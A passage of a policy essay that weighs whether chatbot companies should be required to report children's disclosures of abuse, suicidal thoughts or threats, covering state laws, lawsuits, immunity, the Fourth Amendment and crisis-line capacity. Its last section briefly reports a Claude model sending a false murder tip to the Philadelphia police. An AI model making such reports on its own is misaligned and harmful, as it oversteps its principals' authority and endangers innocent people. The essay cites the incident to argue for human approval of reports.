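Hanson criticizes the laws for leaving operators to guess whether a user has expressed suicidal thoughts. Several states require "evidence-based methods," but Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict someone's intent to attempt suicide outside strict clinical settings. Connecticut's clinical standard may add to the uncertainty. The laws also set no threshold for ending a conversation. This may be an advantage, since a suicidal child could be worse off if the chatbot stopped replying.

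JCOTS raises similar doubts about phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "technically feasible." It points out that the states have no technical agency to clarify vague terms and that their attorneys general are often understaffed.

The criticism is less serious for crisis referrals than for more intrusive responses. SB 243 requires operators to respond to what users express, not to predict who will attempt suicide. An operator that is unsure whether a vague remark counts can show a crisis line anyway, because an unneeded referral does little harm.

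The threshold in Adam's Law matters more because meeting it can lead to a parental alert. The duty begins only if the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and the law sets no standard for how hard the operator must look for threats. An operator with weak detection software would make fewer such determinations, although a prosecutor could argue that its crisis protocol was inadequate. The law makes an exception when a notice would risk serious harm to the child, but it gives no test for deciding when that applies. If a child wrote six weeks ago that her father hits her and now writes about ending her life, the exception protects her only if someone connects the two messages.

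Mandated reporters also have a vague threshold for reporting, but a teacher knows the child, can ask questions and has immunity if she reports in good faith. Neither of California's chatbot laws gives operators a similar immunity for mistaken alerts. An operator that fears lawsuits over both missed dangers and false alarms has good reason to choose the 988 button.

Companies may also challenge the laws under the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or whether users have a right to receive them. A duty to show a hotline number is probably easier to defend than broad limits on what a chatbot may discuss with a teenager, so the crisis referral requirement could survive even if a court struck down other parts of these laws.

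### Early enforcement

State officials have so far relied mainly on older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company over a character that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry." Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it misled consumers into thinking ChatGPT had clinical expertise. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating companion chatbots since September 2025 and has ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Snap, to provide information about how they protect children.

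These cases focus on how companies design and market their chatbots, rather than on a failure to report what a child disclosed. No court appears to have ruled on a claim under SB 243 or New York's law. California's first referral counts are not due until July 2027, and the attorney general has until 2028 to set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. Until then, regulators will depend largely on families, journalists and outside testers to learn whether suicidal children get the referrals the law requires.

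## Should chatbot companies be placed under a duty to report?

On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other chatbot companies, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. This would be voluntary, as none of the new chatbot laws requires it. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors also want a "crisis protocol" for users who show an interest in guns along with violent or suicidal intent. Users would not be able to switch it off by claiming to be role-playing.

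The letters are only a request, and they concern guns, so they do not help a girl whose father hits her. Even people who think companies should do more disagree about whether the law should require companies to report. The main options are a duty to report, permission to report with protection from lawsuits, transfer to a human counselor without telling anyone else, and a duty of care in designing chatbots.

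### A duty to report

Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, proposes copying the federal rule on child abuse material. Companies would have to send a tipline the content that their software flags as a serious threat. The tipline would consult a body of experts, and these experts, not the companies, would make the hardest decision, which is whether to tell the police.

Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, wants chatbot companies to file something like the suspicious-activity reports that banks must send to regulators. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, he argues that the police should decide which threats are credible. He also says that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect badly on its technology. If he is right, this is a strong argument for a legal duty to report, because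 a company has a conflict of interest when reporting a violent user means revealing what its chatbot wrote to them.

The best argument for a duty to report abuse is that the child may have told nobody else. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports that the share of 9- to 12-year-olds who say they told no one about harmful experiences online has risen to match that of older teenagers. A teacher who was the only adult to know of the abuse would have to report it.

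Ambrose opposes most new restrictions on chatbots but wants Congress to impose reporting duties on platforms whose AI companions act as teachers, therapists or nurses. The duty would then depend on the role, as it does for people under state laws. Ambrose admits that the definitions would have to be very clear. Even then, the duty might not cover a child who mentioned a beating to ChatGPT while doing her homework, though it would cover one who confided in a "therapist" character.

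### Permission to report, with immunity

A permissive rule would let a company report a danger without fear of being sued for an honest mistake, but would not require a report. Many states already treat therapists' warnings this way. Staff could use their judgment and would have less reason to report weak cases just to protect themselves, as many professionals did in Pennsylvania.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, describes in The Star how his team assesses users' threats. The team, some of whom used to work in law enforcement, looks into where a user lives, what the user has posted elsewhere and whether the user seems able to carry out the threat. Zadig thinks a company that learns of a threat has an ethical obligation to act, even if it has no legal one.

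Hanson, writing for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, asks policymakers to clarify "safe harbors" for operators that try to balance users' safety with their privacy. The proposal concerns laws on detecting suicide risk, so it supports immunity for crisis responses more directly than immunity for calls to the police.

OpenAI was already free to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account and chose not to. Immunity from lawsuits might not have changed that decision. The company said it worried about how distressing a police interrogation can be for someone who turns out to be harmless, and immunity would not reduce that distress.

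Canada's government has proposed a middle course in Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Chatbot companies would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, if any, for passing chats about serious violence to the RCMP. An opinion article, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objects that this will encourage companies to hand over private chats that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. That could happen, but a regulator that knew the criteria could at least challenge poor ones before an attack.

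### A human counselor and no outside report

Under the third option, the chatbot would offer to connect the child to a trained counselor, not just give a hotline number, and the company would tell nobody else. The child would control who else knows, and the counselor could ask questions that someone reading a transcript cannot. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) calls chatbots "ersatz crisis intake agents" and notes that they encounter suicidal thoughts on a scale that clinicians cannot match. Intake does little good unless the chatbot can then connect people to help.

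Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) come close to this position. They would suggest a hotline after a fleeting mention of suicide, and one called involving parents "the last option." But they would still tell parents about repeated disclosures. Parents in the same study wanted alerts about far more, including sex, drugs and bullying.

Civil liberties advocates object mainly to compulsory monitoring. EFF, a digital rights group, opposes the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would require companies to build monitoring tools for parents. EFF argues that the bill would impose much the same tools on 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted by the Dominican Republic Post, considers forcing companies to build a surveillance system "probably a bridge too far." But Younes acknowledges that chatbots could help people plan mass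 killings and finds that concern hard to dismiss.

This option would not help a threatened classmate if the child refused the transfer. It could still lead to a report, because many counselors are mandated reporters. The transfer would therefore give the decision to report to a trained counselor instead of a content moderator, and the child could still choose whether to identify herself, as she can with Crisis Text Line.

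### A duty of care over design

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when they design, develop and run chatbots. Companies would also have to test their products for child safety and publish the results. The advocacy group thinks such testing would probably have caught ChatGPT for Teens' failures to make crisis referrals before it launched.

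Nonnecke (2026), the same group's senior director of policy, adds in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that lawsuits provide remedies only after a child has been harmed. Nonnecke answers the objection about innovation by pointing to cars and toys, two industries that have thrived under safety rules. Nonnecke also argues that small companies need not fear the duty, because the law would require only what was reasonable for a company in their position.

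In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also favors regulating design. It argues that the response to failures like Tumbler Ridge "cannot simply be" a requirement to monitor private conversations and report them to the police.

Ambrose considers a duty of care too vague. Companies might respond to the threat of lawsuits by removing helpful material about suicide or eating disorders. Instead of age checks for everyone, Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device and that apps would have to check for. A company would then know that a user was a child without asking anyone for identification. But the flag would not reveal who the child was or where she lived, and a neglectful parent might never set it.

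Lawsuits also do little to deter a company with no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to stay in use under license.

A duty of care is better suited to harm that a chatbot causes than to harm that a child reports. It could require a chatbot to reply well when a child says her father hits her, although companies would first have to test such replies. Egal and Taskin argue that developers cannot measure or compare these replies until their safety categories include abuse that a child discloses. Even a perfect reply might not stop the father from hitting her again, so a duty of care works better alongside a reporting rule than in place of one.

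### Would companies stop looking?

If a wider duty covered only what a company actually knows, as the federal one does, it would give companies a reason not to look for abuse. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* advises AI companies to plan their inspections and their reports together. This is sound legal advice, but a company that follows it will know that each new detector could bring more reports, more costs and possible fines, and it might decide not to build one for abuse.

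Experience with abuse images suggests that this fear can be exaggerated. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), although no law required it to look. But these images are illegal to possess and software can easily recognize known ones, whereas a child's account of a beating is legal to store and much harder to detect.

Companies have other reasons to look for suicidal users, including New York's law and lawsuits by bereaved families. They have little such reason to look for disclosures of abuse, so a reporting duty is most likely to backfire for abuse.

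### The Fourth Amendment problem

Legislators could respond by requiring companies to scan chats, but that might violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment restricts the government and anyone acting as its agent, but not a company that searches on its own initiative. If a law turned companies into government agents, courts could exclude the chats they found as evidence, and someone who had planned a shooting might escape conviction.

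The main cases concern images. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is part of the government or its agent, and that it conducted a search when it opened a man's email. In *United States v. Guard* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed about NCMEC but found no proof that the messaging app Kik had acted as its agent. The law required Kik to report what it found but not to search for it. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the defendant had not shown that NCMEC gave Kik "significant encouragement" to use its scanning software.

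Other appeals courts have reached similar results. In *United States v. Carsten Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument that two federal statutes had turned searches by Yahoo and Facebook into government action. *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026), an outline for defense lawyers, lists further rulings in the companies' favor from the First, Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits.

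A duty to report what a company already knows therefore looks fairly safe, but a duty to scan does not. *Internet.gov*, a law review note, argues that strong pressure could be enough to make companies government agents. It analyzes a bill that would have exposed them to costly lawsuits unless they worked to detect abuse images. Zadig likewise warns that forcing companies to do police work could turn their current investigations into unconstitutional searches. Legislators could answer that their aim is to protect children, not to collect evidence, but this would be less convincing if the results went straight to the police.

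Police may also need a warrant to read chats that a company's software reports without human review. In *Johnson*, Google's software sent 19 reports about a man's videos without any employee looking at them, and a detective opened several files without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction without deciding whether the detective had needed one. It noted that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits require no warrant if a file exactly matches one that a company employee viewed earlier, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits do. Each chat is new, so police could hardly argue that somebody had already seen a copy. If an employee read the chat before reporting it, police would have a better argument that they were seeing only what the employee had already seen.

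The problem affects some disclosures more than others. A boy on trial for planning an attack could ask a judge to exclude his own chats. A father on trial for beating his daughter usually could not exclude hers, because Fourth Amendment rights belong to the person whose privacy the search invaded. But the daughter has Fourth Amendment rights too, and a law that made companies search every child's conversations could violate them even if nobody was prosecuted.

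### Can moderators judge?

Moderators may have no clinical training, and they don't know the child's school, family or town. Van Dort's panel of experts would have that training, but it would still be working from a transcript and could not find out which relative is safe to call.

In abuse cases, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a report needs only reasonable suspicion. A moderator who reads "my father hits me" may have enough to meet that standard, though vaguer remarks are harder to judge without knowing the child.

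Marple thinks a threat is in some ways easier to assess in a chatbot conversation than in a search query because the conversation contains much more information. A conversation can also mislead, since some users are writing fiction and some researchers invent credible threats to test the software.

A company can hire better-trained staff, but only its chatbot is in contact with the child. The chatbot could ask her whether she is safe tonight, whether another adult knows and whether she wants someone to contact her. Her answers would make a report more useful, and a person, not the software, could read them and decide whether to send the report.

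### Would children stop confiding?

In interviews, young people describe having this fear with human professionals. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a university student who had recently started counseling was afraid to be honest about suicidal thoughts, partly because they were studying in another state and did not know its reporting laws. Adolescents interviewed for *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* feared their parents' reactions and were unsure what doctors had to tell them. One did not want to answer with parents in the room.

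British children referred to mental health services for suicidality said much the same in *Seen but not heard*. One refused to bring her mother, who was "going through a lot with her husband," because she did not want her to find out. In India, all adults must report child sexual abuse, and *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* describes how some adolescents avoid sexual health services and counseling as a result.

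Such studies explain why young people stay silent, but they don't show how many would stop confiding in a chatbot that had to report. The young people mostly feared parents, hospitals and the authorities. When Hopelab asked young people about the core risks of chatbots, their main concerns included data privacy, along with dependency and harmful advice.

*Non-disclosing youth*, a study of young people who hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists, suggests that clearly discussing confidentiality and its limits could relieve unrealistic fears. Realistic fears would remain, and some teenagers might move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, particularly if a duty applied only to large companies.

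The objection is stronger for suicide than for abuse. Talking can help a suicidal child, so a rule that makes her stop talking removes some of her protection. Talking to a chatbot does not stop a father from hitting his daughter unless it eventually leads her to tell someone who can stop him.

### Abuse: reports to child protection

If a child has told nobody else that a parent is hurting her and the company stays silent, her situation does not change. The best first step is to offer her a counselor who can explain what a report would involve and help her make it. A narrow legal duty to report could cover the remaining cases in which an employee has read a clear disclosure and the company can identify the child. In less clear cases, it would be enough to permit companies to report and give them legal immunity when they do.

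The report should go to the child protection agency where the child lives. A company may not know where that is, so it would probably need a national clearinghouse to forward reports. NCMEC does this for sexual exploitation, but its process would be too slow for a child in immediate danger. In *Guard*, for example, Kik sent its first report on September 18, 2020. A state investigator asked the internet provider for the customer's name on October 31, and police arrested the suspect the following April.

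Tracing a child through her internet connection is also dangerous because the account holder is probably one of her parents, and may be the one she has accused. A clearinghouse would have to warn the local agency not to start by calling the account holder.

Child protection agencies already receive about 84,000 referrals a week and could not handle a large increase in reports from chatbot companies. No company has published the rate at which teenagers disclose abuse to its chatbot, but if a hypothetical one in 1,000 of 10 million teenage users did so in a given week and the company reported each of them, it would add 10,000 referrals, or about 12%. A duty to report every automated flag would be reckless without more caseworkers.

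### Self-harm: counselors first

Transferring the child to a counselor is the best of the four options for suicidal thoughts. Cha and colleagues found support among child safety experts for pointing children to helplines, and one expert said they would give the same advice. A company should also be allowed, with immunity, to call emergency services if a child is at imminent risk and refuses help. A duty to report every suicidal thought would be stricter than anything California requires of therapists.

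The natural recipient is 988 or a similar crisis line, where the counselor could bring in a parent or another safe adult if they think it would help. CHILD USA thinks legislators could require rapid escalation to a human, among other design duties, without violating the First Amendment.

Crisis lines would need more staff. In the earlier example of 10 million teenagers, software with 99% specificity would flag about 113,000 a week, most of them wrongly. That is roughly 490,000 a month, more than the 460,000 calls 988 received in September 2025. If one in ten accepted a transfer, the lines would get 49,000 extra contacts a month. They could probably handle that with more funding, and it would be fair to ask the chatbot companies for some of it.

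### Threats: the strongest argument for a duty

A reporting duty is easiest to justify when the person in danger is not part of the conversation and cannot ask for help. Van Dort points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

The effect of a duty would depend on its wording. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal threshold would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it had when it decided not to report. Van Dort accepts that a duty limited to credible, imminent threats might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI has since told Canadian lawmakers it would have referred the banned account under its new protocols. OpenAI's own rule may therefore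 now be stricter than the law some of its critics want, but the company could relax it at any time.

A better legal threshold would resemble the one for therapists, covering any serious threat of violence against an identifiable person or group, such as the pupils of one school, whether or not the attack seems imminent. A trained person would have to read the conversation before the company reported it.

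Police would receive the most serious cases but could not deal with every flag, because nearly all would be false alarms. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns in The Star that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable." Van Dort's panel could filter the reports if it worked around the clock. A school's threat assessment team is often a better recipient for a remark about a classmate, because it can talk to both children. Mental health crisis teams, which the prosecutors suggest, also make sense for a teenager who seems more distressed than dangerous.

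### Who should bear the duty?

A duty on the model could not be enforced, because a court cannot fine or jail software. A Claude model once sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which is reason enough to have a person approve each report. The model's job would be to reply well, ask sensible questions and tell the child honestly what might happen next.

The case for placing a personal duty on reviewers is stronger. According to Van Dort, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, and British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders overruled a recommendation to call the police. In California, a principal who overruled a teacher in this way could go to jail. But a contractor who reads hundreds of conversations a day and risks prosecution over any one of them would report almost everything.

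The company should therefore bear the duty to report, as it does for child abuse material. It chooses the software, sets the thresholds and decides how many reviewers to hire. The law could still forbid managers to punish an employee who reports a danger in good faith, a protection teachers have. A company would have less reason to report every child who sounded unhappy if regulators penalized it for running a poor system rather than for each child it missed.
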